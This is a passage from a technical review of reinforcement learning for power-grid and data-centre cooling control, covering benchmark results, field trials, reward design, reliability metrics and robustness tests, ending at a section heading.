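| Learned agent | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Random output | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| All generators at maximum | 93.3% | 8.4% |
| All generators at half of maximum | 85.6% | 97.0% |

The learned agent has the highest win rate on both grids, but a fixed setting comes close on each. On the larger grid, running everything at half power gives eight fewer wins per thousand episodes, a difference that could be due to chance. Trying both fixed settings on each grid and keeping the better one would give win rates of 93.3% and 97.0% without any learning.

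The agent may have learned little more than a good fixed setting for each grid. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that most of its actions are similar, which they attribute to the small differences between the states it observes. It also had little opportunity to learn anything more complex, because 300 episodes of up to three stages allow at most 900 decisions. A comparison with a standard optimiser that recalculates generator settings after each stage would show whether responding to the damage brings any further benefit.

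### What does the learned policy add?

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which van der Sar and colleagues kept the same trained agents and changed only the activation threshold. All agents in this table trained with a threshold of 95% on the 14-substation grid, without an opponent.

| Threshold in the test | Episodes completed | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
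| 90% | 42.4% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 78.6% | 87.3% |
| 99% | 91.6% | 95.8% |

With a threshold of 80%, the agents did slightly worse than the do-nothing baseline, which survived 20.9% of the steps. With a threshold of 99%, the same neural networks completed more than 90% of episodes. At 80%, the agents were acting on more lightly loaded grids than they had trained on. This explains part of the poor result but not most of it, since agents both trained and tested at 80% still completed only 13% of episodes. The learned policy helps when a line is about to overload but does harm when the grid is fairly healthy.

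The threshold alone cannot explain the result at 99%, because survival could only rise from 21% to 96% through the actions taken above it. The experiment doesn't show how good those actions have to be. Testing an agent that acts at random above the same threshold would show how much of the gain requires learning. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a random policy, plain PPO and greedy simulation as baselines. For the 118-substation grid, it replaces greedy simulation with a topology-only version of the 2023 competition winner.

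A rule that reconnects power lines matters only when something disconnects them. Without an opponent, trained agents used the rule less than once in 200 episodes, and removing it made no clear difference. Against the opponent, they used it three or four times per episode. Agents that trained and tested with the rule survived 5.7% of the steps, those that did without it survived 3.8%, and the do-nothing baseline survived 1.9%. So about half of the improvement over doing nothing came from a simple rule that takes only a few lines of code. A fairer baseline would do nothing except reconnect lines, and it would probably account for some of the other half.

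Agents can also come to depend on a rule. When van der Sar and colleagues trained agents with a rule that restored the original topology on a safe grid, the best combination of thresholds completed 88.8% of episodes, ten percentage points more than without the rule. When they switched the rule off after training, the same agents completed only 34%, because they had learned to respond to danger but not to restore the topology afterwards.

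The effect of look-ahead is harder to separate from that of learning, because in an AlphaZero-style controller each can improve the other. *Learning to Run Power Networks* compared search guided by a neural network with search without that guidance. The guided version survived 7,250 of 8,064 steps, and the unguided version survived 7,220 after far fewer training steps. The study suggests that search and physics-based rules may contribute more to grid control than the learned policy does.

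This result probably means that the neural network learned by copying the search instead of by trial and error, not that the network is unnecessary. In both versions, the network trains on the actions that the search found best. The unguided version still improved with training, which pure search would not be expected to do.

Training networks to imitate other programs may be the most promising use of learning on these grids. Van der Sar and colleagues report that networks trained only to imitate a greedy program have outperformed it while using less computing time. A 2025 variant trains the network on the simulated line loadings that follow every action, not just on the best action. It outperformed the leading reinforcement learning agents on the 118-substation grid.

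There is also some direct evidence that reinforcement learning can find solutions that a greedy agent misses. When van der Sar and colleagues cut the list of actions from 133 to nine, the greedy agent completed 19% of episodes and PPO completed 27%. With so few actions, an agent often cannot fix a problem in one step, and an action that looks second-best now may leave the grid in a better position later. But with 73 or more actions, the greedy agent was far ahead again.

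The case for learning is weaker for changes to generation, known as redispatch. The agents that learned redispatch did badly in both benchmarks that tested it, and the two best teams in 2023 used an optimiser for it instead. None of these comparisons tests the optimiser on its own, so how much it contributed to those teams' success is also unknown.

Learning could still be worthwhile on large grids if it makes choosing actions faster. The greedy agent in the survey needed about 2.8 milliseconds to simulate each action. At that rate, trying all of the roughly 67,000 substation reconfigurations on the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes, which only just fits into a five-minute step, and each simulation takes longer on a larger grid. Trying every pair of successive actions would take almost five months. A program therefore has to narrow the list first. A neural network can do that,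 as one did for the 2020 winners, but the 2022 runner-up used a fixed list of 314 actions. A learned shortlist is therefore evidence for learning only if it performs better than a good fixed one.

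## What has been shown on real infrastructure and beyond transmission grids?

Learned controllers have run real cooling systems for months at a time and cut their energy use. In the one trial that published a comparison, the agent stayed within safety limits about as often as the old controller. In East China, agents have worked with live data from power-grid control rooms, but the published results come from grid software, not from measurements on the lines. European operators still test their agents in simulation. None of these trials measured whether blackouts or equipment failures became rarer.

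| Site | Test | Agent's authority | Saving | Safety limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City grid in Jiangsu | Six weeks, 2019–20 | Voltage settings, evaluated in software | 3.6% of line losses | 1,014 of 1,019 voltage breaches fixed |
| Provincial grid in East China | Snapshots, partly from January–July 2020 | Voltage and generator settings, evaluated in software | About 1% of line losses | All breaches in the tests fixed |
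| Google data centres | Nine months, 2017–18 | Direct control | 12%, rising to about 30% of cooling energy | No breach rate given |
| Two commercial sites | Three months each | Direct control | 9% and 13% of cooling energy | Kept about as often as before |
| Production data centre | 2,000 hours | Direct control | 14–21% of cooling energy | No breaches |

### Voltage control in East China

State Grid, the Chinese grid company, installed a reinforcement learning agent in the control centre of its Jiangsu branch in November 2019. The agent's task was voltage control, which Grid2Op leaves to the simulator. It worked on the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants with 12 generators. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the grid and chose a voltage setting for each plant. The aim was to keep every voltage between 0.97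 and 1.07 times its nominal level, keep lines within their limits and reduce the energy lost in them.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The agent found valid settings for 99.41% of them, all but about 43. In 1,019 snapshots, at least one voltage was outside its limits. The agent fixed 1,014 of these completely and improved the other five. Line losses were 3.6% lower on average than before the agent acted.

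These results come from the control centre's own power-flow software, which calculated the effect of each setting. The team described a separate pilot, still under way, that would let an agent's commands switch equipment automatically in a small zone, which suggests that the city-wide agent was not yet allowed to do this.

The reported success rate is probably too high. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them and then set aside a fifth for testing, so at least 80% of the test snapshots probably had a copy in the training set. Six weeks of snapshots taken every five minutes should come to about 12,100, so roughly 40% are missing. The agent trained only on snapshots for which the flow equations had a solution, and there may be no solution when a grid is close to collapse.

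*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) reports further tests in an unnamed provincial control centre in East China. Soft actor-critic is an algorithm that keeps an agent exploring by rewarding it for varied actions as well as good results. The voltage agent trained on about 6,000 snapshots and fixed every violation in the remaining 3,000 or so, in at most two rounds of adjustments. A version that also aimed to reduce losses lowered them by about 1%.

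A second agent dealt with overloads by changing the output of 150 generators. It used 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020, a third of them for testing. It had to keep five important transmission corridors below 90% of their limits, a threshold known in the control room as the "pink line". It did so in at most three rounds, changing generation by no more than 5%. A more general version, covering every line of 200 kilovolts and above, needed up to four rounds and changes of up to 8%.

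The province already had an automatic voltage control system running around the clock, and the agent was added on top of it. This is sensible for reliability because the old system keeps working if the agent stops. The agent also fixed problems the existing system had left unsolved. But the study doesn't test a standard optimiser on the same problems, so it can't show that learning was necessary. It also doesn't report how many minutes the real grid spent outside its limits before and after the agent was deployed, which would be the most direct evidence of an improvement.

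### Google's data centres

A data centre that loses cooling has to shut down its servers. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe how Google and its AI company DeepMind automated the control of cooling. From 2016, a program recommended settings and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found that this took too much effort and asked for a version that would apply the settings itself. By August 2018, several data centres were using one.

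Every five minutes, the program reads thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently or that would break the operators' safety rules, then picks the most efficient of the rest. A local control system checks the choice against its own limits. If the program breaks a limit, control passes to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google also confined the program to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, giving up some savings for reliability.

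Each unit of cooling took 12% less energy than its historical level when direct control began, and about 30% less nine months later. Because this compares the data centre with its own past rather than with a similar one under the old controller, changes in weather, equipment or computing load could account for part of the gain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that an earlier Google figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy in 2016, drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable but don't say how often it broke a limit, how often the fallback took over, or whether cooling failures became less common.

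It is also debatable whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source, because the program might have used predictive control, which forecasts the results of each action with a model and picks the best one. Later work by DeepMind and Google makes reinforcement learning more likely, since it describes its learning algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres.

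### Two buildings with alternating controllers

That later work, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), is the best-designed field trial here. The researchers tested an agent at two sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. One site was a cooling plant for several university buildings, and the other served a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, the agent and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

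The agent used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use site. Trane had tuned those rules beforehand, so the saving might be larger in a typical building.

The reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step, with no penalty for breaching a safety limit. Luo and colleagues knew that small breaches were tolerable, but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" from the people who ran the buildings. They therefore handled safety outside the reward, with 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

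The agent could always obey the first group, because it knew its own settings. For the second it had to predict. It generated up to 100,000 permitted actions and estimated the effect of each with several neural networks that had learned from the same data. An action stayed on the list only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ measures how much they disagree, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. Suppose the water must not rise above 45°F, the average prediction is 44.2°F and σ is 0.5. With α = 1 the action passes, at 44.7°F. With α = 2 it fails, at 45.2°F. The agent usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin for uncertainty. Sometimes it tried an uncertain action on purpose, to learn from it, but only one that had passed the safety filter.

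If no action met all the limits, the old controller took over. This happened because some limits contradicted each other. In other cases, the old controller broke limits that the agent had to obey. The building managers had never had to write down all their limits before, and the researchers spent much time revising the list with them. A designer of penalties for a power grid would face the same difficulty, since operators may recognise a bad state at once but struggle to define every bad state in advance.

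The agent stayed within the sensor limits about as often as the old rules did. So the trial shows that an agent can save energy without an obvious loss of safety, but not that it makes a building safer. The trial also provides little evidence about extreme conditions, because the tests took place mostly between the hot and cold seasons. The agent's advantage shrank when the weather was hot and demand was high, which is when the equipment runs close to its capacity and a mistake would matter most.

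Learning from the existing controller's records was a problem because its rules nearly always chose the same settings. The networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the weather and the load alone, so their average error was low but they couldn't predict the effects of the agent's actions. The researchers discovered this by checking a few dozen known relationships, such as that running two chillers at low demand uses more energy than running one. They selected the networks' inputs more carefully and trained only on data from the agent's own days in control, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. A grid operator with years of records could have the same problem, because operators rarely try bad actions to see what happens.

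Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, and the agent chose everything else. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so to choose the number itself, the agent would have had to predict two hours ahead whether one fewer would be enough. For its other decisions, it used a forecast of only 15 minutes.

### Other data centres

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a limited set of operating records, then had it directly control the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre in experiments totalling 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The agent saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limit.

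Meta used a simulator instead of letting an agent learn on the live system, where it could breach service requirements or let temperatures become unsafe, according to *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Meta's engineers combined records from thousands of sensors with simulated conditions that the buildings had not yet experienced.

Results from data centres also favour checking actions over adjusting the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes an agent that first imitated an existing controller and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. This reduced temperature violations far more than changing the reward did, and still saved substantial power. The review also finds that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*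 (2026) likewise describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as at an early stage.

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a cautious route from simulation to use:

1. The agent trains in a simulator, where designers also build the rules that stop it from breaking limits.
2. It controls a small physical test system.
3. It runs in "shadow mode" at a real data centre. It receives live data and computes decisions, but the software only records them next to those of the existing controller.
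4. It takes control of a non-critical part of the site under supervision.

Only the first stage was complete when the benchmark appeared. Shadow mode carries no risk, but a record of the agent's proposals cannot show where a long series of its own decisions would have led, because the existing controller's actions determine what happens next. The East China tests have a similar limit, since each snapshot starts from wherever the existing controls have left the grid.

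### Trials with European operators

The largest European effort, AI4REALNET, covers electricity, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AIODP, a European platform that lists AI projects. The researchers simulate power grids with Grid2Op, trains with Flatland and aircraft with BlueSky. The project's intended final product is an assistant for human operators. A report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a tool that displays recommendations with measures of how robust and understandable they are. Slides from AI4REALNET (2026) show several kinds of reinforcement learning agent connected to this display, along with an alarm function.

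The project's demonstrations have taken place in these simulators. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes plans to transfer the assistant to real transmission grids, where it would have to cope with imperfect data and alert the operator when the data are too poor for it to act alone. The software continues as AINETUS, an open-source project. LF Energy, a foundation for energy software, lists it at its "sandbox" stage.

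German operators are taking a similar approach. In the ODAL project, researchers developed assistance functions for control rooms with regular feedback from the transmission operators 50Hertz, TenneT and TransnetBW, and tested them in real-time simulation (Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, *ODAL*). In April 2026, Fraunhofer IOSB-AST also presented GridCompanion, an assistant that helps control-room staff with their analyses but, according to VDE (2026), does not intervene in the grid.

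These projects limit the harm that a bad recommendation could do, but they make success harder to measure. If an operator rejects half of an agent's suggestions, the result depends on the operator's judgement as well as the agent's. Checking every suggestion can also take more effort than operators think it is worth, as Google found. According to the CORDIS description of a newer EU project, AI adoption has been slow because operators are reluctant to use methods they can't fully understand.

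### Microgrids and local voltage

A microgrid is a small network with its own generators and storage, which can run connected to the main grid or alone. Aliyeva and Babazade, in *Reliability-Oriented Microgrid Control Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated one with 50 kilowatts (kW) of solar panels, a 30 kW wind turbine, a 200 kilowatt-hour battery, a 60 kW diesel generator and a 40 kW connection to the main grid. The agents, trained on 5,000 simulated days, decided when to use the battery, start the diesel generator and trade power with the main grid. The reward went up for stable operation and self-sufficiency and down for interruptions, but the paper doesn't include a formula or weights.

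The best agent, trained with PPO, reduced the probability of failing to meet demand by more than 40% compared with a rule-based controller. Unlike the cooling trials, this study measured reliability directly. But the reduction is relative, and the text doesn't give the underlying probabilities. A fall from 10% to 6% would matter far more to consumers than one from 0.1% to 0.06%.

The consumers use about 850 kilowatt-hours a day, or 35 kW on average. The diesel generator can supply 60 kW and the grid connection another 40 kW, so together they could meet almost three times the average demand without any solar, wind or battery power. Supply should therefore fall short only during high peaks, when the main grid is unavailable, or when the controller makes a poor decision. If poor decisions caused most of the baseline's shortages, better rules might have prevented them without any learning.

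Controlling voltage is a growing problem on the distribution grids that supply homes, because solar panels raise it around midday. *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) treats voltage control as a constrained MDP, in which the agent keeps voltages within limits while reducing energy losses and wear on equipment.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) gives two common rewards for such tasks. One deducts the distance of every voltage from its nominal level, and the other deducts only the distance outside the permitted range. In their benchmark *PowerZooJax*, Pan and colleagues reward low losses and record the number of connection points outside the range as a separate cost. Suppose three points have voltages of 1.00, 1.04 and 1.07 times the nominal level, and the range is 0.95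 to 1.05:

| Measure | Value | If the third voltage rises to 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from nominal | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| Distance outside the range | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Points outside the range (cost) | 1 | 1 |

The first measure penalizes the permitted voltage of 1.04, so the agent may spend energy or wear out equipment correcting it unnecessarily. The third gives the same penalty for a slight breach as for a dangerous one. The second fits the operator's aim best, but it gives no warning until a voltage has left the range.

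The review lists 17 studies of safe voltage control, and 11 of them impose a strict limit at every moment instead of a limit on the total. Such strict limits are more practical for voltage control than for a transmission grid in danger of a cascade, because a small change in a device's settings usually has a small and predictable effect on nearby voltages.

### Rewards that are never positive

Both voltage rewards are at most zero, and so are the usual rewards for heating and cooling. Sinergym's *Rewards*, the documentation of a package for simulated building control, uses

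r = −ωλ_P P − (1 − ω)λ_T D,

where P is the power in watts and D is how many degrees the temperature lies outside the comfort range. The weight ω divides the importance between energy and comfort, and the two λ constants bring watts and degrees to a similar scale. With the default values (ω = 0.5, λ_P = 0.0001 and λ_T = 1), using 10 kW deducts 0.5 points, and so does one degree of discomfort.

This trade-off may suit an office but not a large data centre. If cooling takes 1,000 kW, a 1% saving would offset the penalty for letting the temperature go one degree beyond its limit. The documentation warns users to adjust the constants for other buildings. Another version of the reward counts comfort only during working hours, from 9 am to 7 pm by default. That makes sense for an office, but in a server room it would remove the penalty for overheating at night.

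As on the power grid, negative rewards are safe here only if the agent can't end a run early. Luo and colleagues' agent met this condition because it always compared energy use over the same period ahead. If a rule ended the run when a room overheated, the agent could avoid further penalties by letting the room overheat, just as a grid agent could by causing an early blackout.

Positive rewards can backfire in the opposite way when a run ends in success. In Jiangsu, each training run began with one snapshot and ended once every limit was met and losses had fallen by a target amount, for example 0.5%. If d is the relative change in losses, the reward after each adjustment was

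- 50 − 1,000d if all limits were met and losses fell
- −1 − 50d if all limits were met and losses did not fall, or rose by less than 2%
- −100 if all limits were met but losses rose by 2% or more
- a penalty based on the size of the breaches if any limit was broken.

A loss reduction of 0.5% earns 55 points and ends the run, while one of 0.4% earns 54 points and lets the run continue. An agent could therefore earn more by staying just below the target, collecting 540 points over ten adjustments. The real agent evidently didn't learn to do this, since it reduced losses by 3.6% on average, but a reward of −1 for every adjustment before the target would have removed the incentive.

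The penalty for a breach was also small. For a voltage of 1.08 times nominal, above the upper limit of 1.07, the formula deducts about 0.00001 points if it uses voltages relative to nominal, or about 0.5 if it uses kilovolts on a 220-kilovolt grid. But the agent received a reward of −100 if it met every limit while losses rose by 2%. If correcting a voltage had required higher losses, the agent would have scored better by leaving the breach uncorrected. Its high success rate suggests that this conflict was rare, but a reward meant to put safety first should not depend on the conflict being rare.

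### Programmes and rules in 2026

The US Department of Energy is funding AI grid tools through its Genesis Mission. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) lists three purposes for them: managing grid operations, speeding up the studies needed before new plants and consumers can connect, and supporting operators in real time. None of these requires reinforcement learning, since forecasting models, optimisers or language models could serve all three. The programme alone is therefore not evidence that learning agents will soon run the US grid.

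The US National Academies scheduled a public workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 October 2026. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher on its planning committee, argues in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that the aim should be a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or is attacked. Zonouz's laboratory has shown that false data can mislead such systems. This is a particular danger for an agent that relies on sensor readings, because a fallback that uses the same false data may not detect the problem.

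On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order defines AI to include systems that make recommendations as well as those that make decisions, so it would cover an agent that only advises. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Its requirements for such systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

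## What would it take to show that reliability has risen?

Counting blackouts alone would take far too long. Suppose a transmission grid has one blackout every ten years and an agent halves that rate. To detect the improvement reliably, a trial would need about 470 years of operation with the agent and another 470 without it. A convincing case therefore needs evidence from more frequent events, such as overloads, from simulations of rare failures, and from a field trial whose terms the researchers fix in advance.

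### How utilities measure reliability

Utilities report how often customers lose power and for how long. The *2025 Reliability Report* (2026) from Indiana's utility regulator, the IURC, defines the two usual indices, which are usually measured over a year. The system average interruption frequency index (SAIFI) is the number of interruptions per customer, and the system average interruption duration index (SAIDI) is the number of minutes without power per customer. If a failure cuts off 200,000 of a utility's million customers for three hours, it adds 0.2 to SAIFI and 36 minutes to SAIDI.

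Grid planners use loss-of-load probability (LOLP) to measure reliability. It is the probability that demand exceeds generating capacity during a given period. PS-Wiki's *Loss-of-Load Probability* takes this definition from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. A related measure, loss-of-load expectation, is the expected number of periods with a shortage. Many North American planners aim for "1 day in 10 years".

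Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric*, warn that a target of one day with a shortage in 10 years is not the same as a target of 24 hours of shortage in 10 years. A grid with a one-hour shortage on each of 24 days in that period would meet the 24-hour target but have 24 times as many days with shortages as the one-day target allows.

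Mean time between failures (MTBF) is total operating time divided by the number of failures. Aliyeva and Babazade list it among the measures in their microgrid study but give no values for it.

### Why steps survived do not convert into these measures

By default, Grid2Op ends an episode when the first consumer loses power. The result doesn't show how many customers the failure would eventually have affected or how long repairs would have taken, so it can't be used to calculate SAIFI or SAIDI. It can't be used to calculate LOLP either, because LOLP measures a shortage of generation, and a grid with plenty of generation can still black out when its lines overload.

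Mean time between failures (MTBF) seems easier to calculate, but a figure from test scenarios applies to a real grid only if real weeks are equally hard. The original PPO agent tested by van der Sar and colleagues survived 87.3% of the steps and failed in 21.4% of its four-week episodes, which works out at one blackout per 114 days of operation in those scenarios.

The share of steps survived is not enough to calculate even the mean time between failures (MTBF). A survival rate of 90% could mean that one episode in ten fails at the start, or that every episode fails on its 26th day. The MTBF is 252 days in the first case and 25 in the second.

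Utilities' reliability indices are also a poor test of an agent that works on the transmission grid. Eto, LaCommare and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution system versus bulk power system*, attribute at least 94% of US interruptions by duration, and 92% by frequency, to local distribution grids. An agent that prevented all the remaining interruptions would therefore lower SAIDI, which measures duration, by at most 6% and SAIFI, which measures frequency, by at most 8%.

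Ordinary year-to-year changes can be much larger. Portland General Electric (2026), a utility in Oregon, reported that its SAIFI improved by nearly 25% in 2025. If a utility installed an agent just before such a year, anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the agent with the whole improvement.

Much of the variation comes from storms. The average US customer spent 11 hours without power in 2024, and major events such as hurricanes accounted for 80% of that time, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Utilities therefore also report the indices without major events. Under the industry standard, a day counts as a major event if its interruption minutes exceed a threshold based on the previous five years, according to the agency.

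Including or excluding major events can change whether reliability appears to have improved. In New England, the average outage time per customer over a year (SAIDI) fell by 13% from 2023 to 2024 with major events included but rose by 4% without them, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

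A run of tests without a failure doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance that n independent episodes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table applies the exact formula to four-week episodes.

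| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound per episode | Blackout rate the tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | One every 5 months |
| 100 | 3% | One every 2.6 years |
| 390 | 0.8% | One every 10 years |
| 1,004 | 0.3% | One every 26 years |

A controller that completed all 16 test scenarios in *Beyond Scripted Search* could still have a blackout in 17% of episodes. Rerunning the scenarios would add little evidence, because each one replays the same demand and production. In the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, the greedy program completed every test episode, probably about 100 of them if the survey used the standard set of 1,004 scenarios.

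Showing that a controller has blackouts less than once every ten years takes about 390 episodes without a failure, or 30 years of simulated operation. With one failure, it takes about 620 episodes, and with two, about 820.

The public 14-substation grid has enough scenarios for this. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) lists 1,004, so researchers could set aside 390 for testing and still have more than 600 for training. But the formula assumes that the episodes are independent. If many of them contain the same kind of cold spell, they provide less evidence than 390 independent episodes would.

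Showing that one controller is better than another takes even more data. Suppose failures occur at random, at rates of λ₁ and λ₂ per year. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs roughly

7.85 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

years under each controller. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05, this gives the 470 years mentioned at the start. If the agent instead reduced overloads from 100 a year to 50, about six months under each controller would be enough. Overloads tend to come in clusters on difficult days, so a real trial would need longer.

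Simulation has an advantage because both controllers can be tested on the same scenarios. Only scenarios in which one fails and the other survives help show which is more reliable. If there are six of these and the agent survives all six, that is fairly strong evidence that the agent is better, since two equally good controllers would produce a split this one-sided, in either direction, only about 3% of the time.

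### Hard tests can rank controllers but not predict outages

Benchmark designers make their scenarios hard on purpose, because they could not rank controllers that all passed. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), an attacker disconnects random lines up to four times a day. On a grid with 20 lines, each line could be disconnected 73 times a year on average, far more often than a real transmission line suddenly fails. The 118-substation test in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* lets an opponent disconnect three lines in the same five-minute step, one in each area of the grid.

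To turn such results into an outage rate, researchers need to know how often each condition occurs in reality:

blackouts per year = sum over all conditions of (times the condition occurs per year × chance that it leads to a blackout).

Suppose the loss of a certain line at peak demand leads to a blackout 20% of the time under the old controller and 10% of the time under the agent. If the line is lost at peak demand once every five years, that means a blackout every 25 years under the old controller and every 50 years under the agent. But if the agent also had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a blackout on any ordinary day, that would add one about every 27 years. The agent would then be worse overall, but it would still do better on a test made up only of line losses.

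### Simulating rare events

Rare-event simulation makes failures more common in a simulation and then corrects for the increase. Engineers have used it to estimate generation shortages and the risk of cascading blackouts.

One method, importance sampling, changes the probabilities of the events that lead to failure. Suppose a blackout happens only when two particular lines fail on the same day, and each fails independently with a daily probability of 0.001. The combined probability is one in a million, so an ordinary simulation would need about 100 million days to produce 100 blackouts. If researchers raise each line's probability to 0.1, they need only about 10,000 days. Each simulated blackout then counts as (0.001/0.1)² = 0.0001 of a blackout, so the estimated daily probability is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million.

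Another method, splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. A cascade might begin with an overload, followed by the loss of one line, the loss of another and finally a blackout. The simulator saves the state of each run that reaches a stage and starts many new runs from those states. If the chances of passing the four stages are 10%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the probability of a blackout is their product, 0.01%. With 1,000 runs per stage, the researchers would expect at least 50 successes at every stage, whereas 4,000 ordinary runs would probably produce no blackout.

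Either method can miss failures that a new controller introduces. If researchers choose the dangerous pairs of lines from experience with human operators, they may rarely test the unusual topologies that an agent creates. They should also search for conditions in which the agent makes bad decisions.

The simulator must also be able to represent the failure. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after voltages rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, calls the blackout the first of its kind. In the usual Grid2Op task, the simulator handles voltage control, so even 1,000 simulated years without a failure would be almost no evidence that an agent could prevent such an event.

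### How agents cope with unfamiliar conditions

Sensors can fail, and attackers can falsify their readings. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a published agent on 35 episodes of up to four weeks on the 14-substation grid. They altered the readings the agent received but left the grid itself unchanged, using three programs:

- The first imitated random faults. It replaced a reading with zero or multiplied it by a random factor, for half an hour on average.
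- The second altered readings by up to 10% at every step, in whichever direction made the agent's best action look worse. The limit was 10% because, according to earlier research, standard checks on grid data can't detect changes up to that size.
- The third used reinforcement learning to choose when to attack and which readings to change.

Against the first two programs, the agent in most cases survived more than 90% as long as it did with correct readings. Against the third, it survived less than 30% as long. The third program changed 53 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, while the most frequent random faults changed 34, so its effect probably came more from the timing of the changes than from their greater number. A test that uses only random noise can therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

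The table compares these results with other tests of changed conditions. The figures for false readings are percentages of the agent's survival time with correct readings, and the other figures are percentages of the full episode.

| Change | Controller | Survival before | Survival after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random false readings, 20% chance of a new one per step | Published agent | 100% | About 95% | Tjhay and colleagues |
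| False readings chosen by a learning attacker | Published agent | 100% | Under 30% | Tjhay and colleagues |
| One line lost | PPO | 82% | 25% | Malik |
| One line lost | PPO with a safety check | 94% | 79% | Malik |
| Repeated line attacks | PPO trained for each condition | 87% | 6% | van der Sar and colleagues |
| 36 substations instead of 14, with line attacks | PPO trained on each grid, with a recovery rule | 97% | 29% | Marchesini and colleagues |

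Malik's figures may be unreliable. The two-level agent's perfect record in the stress tests also covers less than 14 days of operation, so by the formula above it can't rule out more than 70 blackouts a year under the same conditions. Malik then moved a controller to an unfamiliar grid without retraining, and it survived 190 of 200 steps on average.

Changes in demand have received less attention, though the constrained agent's overloads rose by half when Pan and colleagues raised demand by 15%. Marchesini and colleagues note that Grid2Op's demand and production data are realistic but synthetic, and that real grids can have thousands of connection points. Even scenarios kept out of training therefore come from the same synthetic source as the training data.

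Training against line attacks may improve reliability. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues found that it lowered the agents' rewards during training but made separate training runs more alike. They interpret this similarity as a sign of robustness, although the runs could all share the same weakness. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, agents that also learned to switch less often and stay closer to the original topology kept the grid running longer under random line losses than agents trained on a single reward.

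Random attacks do not fully test N-1 security. The opponent in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* picks from a preset list of lines, so the test never covers the loss of any other line. Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing every single-component loss or designing attacks for the particular agent. On a small grid, testing every line loss is practical. With 20 lines and 8,064 steps, it takes about 161,000 simulations per episode, or less than eight minutes at the speed of the greedy agent in the survey.

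None of these tests has an agreed pass mark. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but Tjhay and colleagues note that it does not specify a detailed method for measuring robustness. They propose measures but leave the thresholds to future work with the people who make decisions on the grid.

### A trial in four steps

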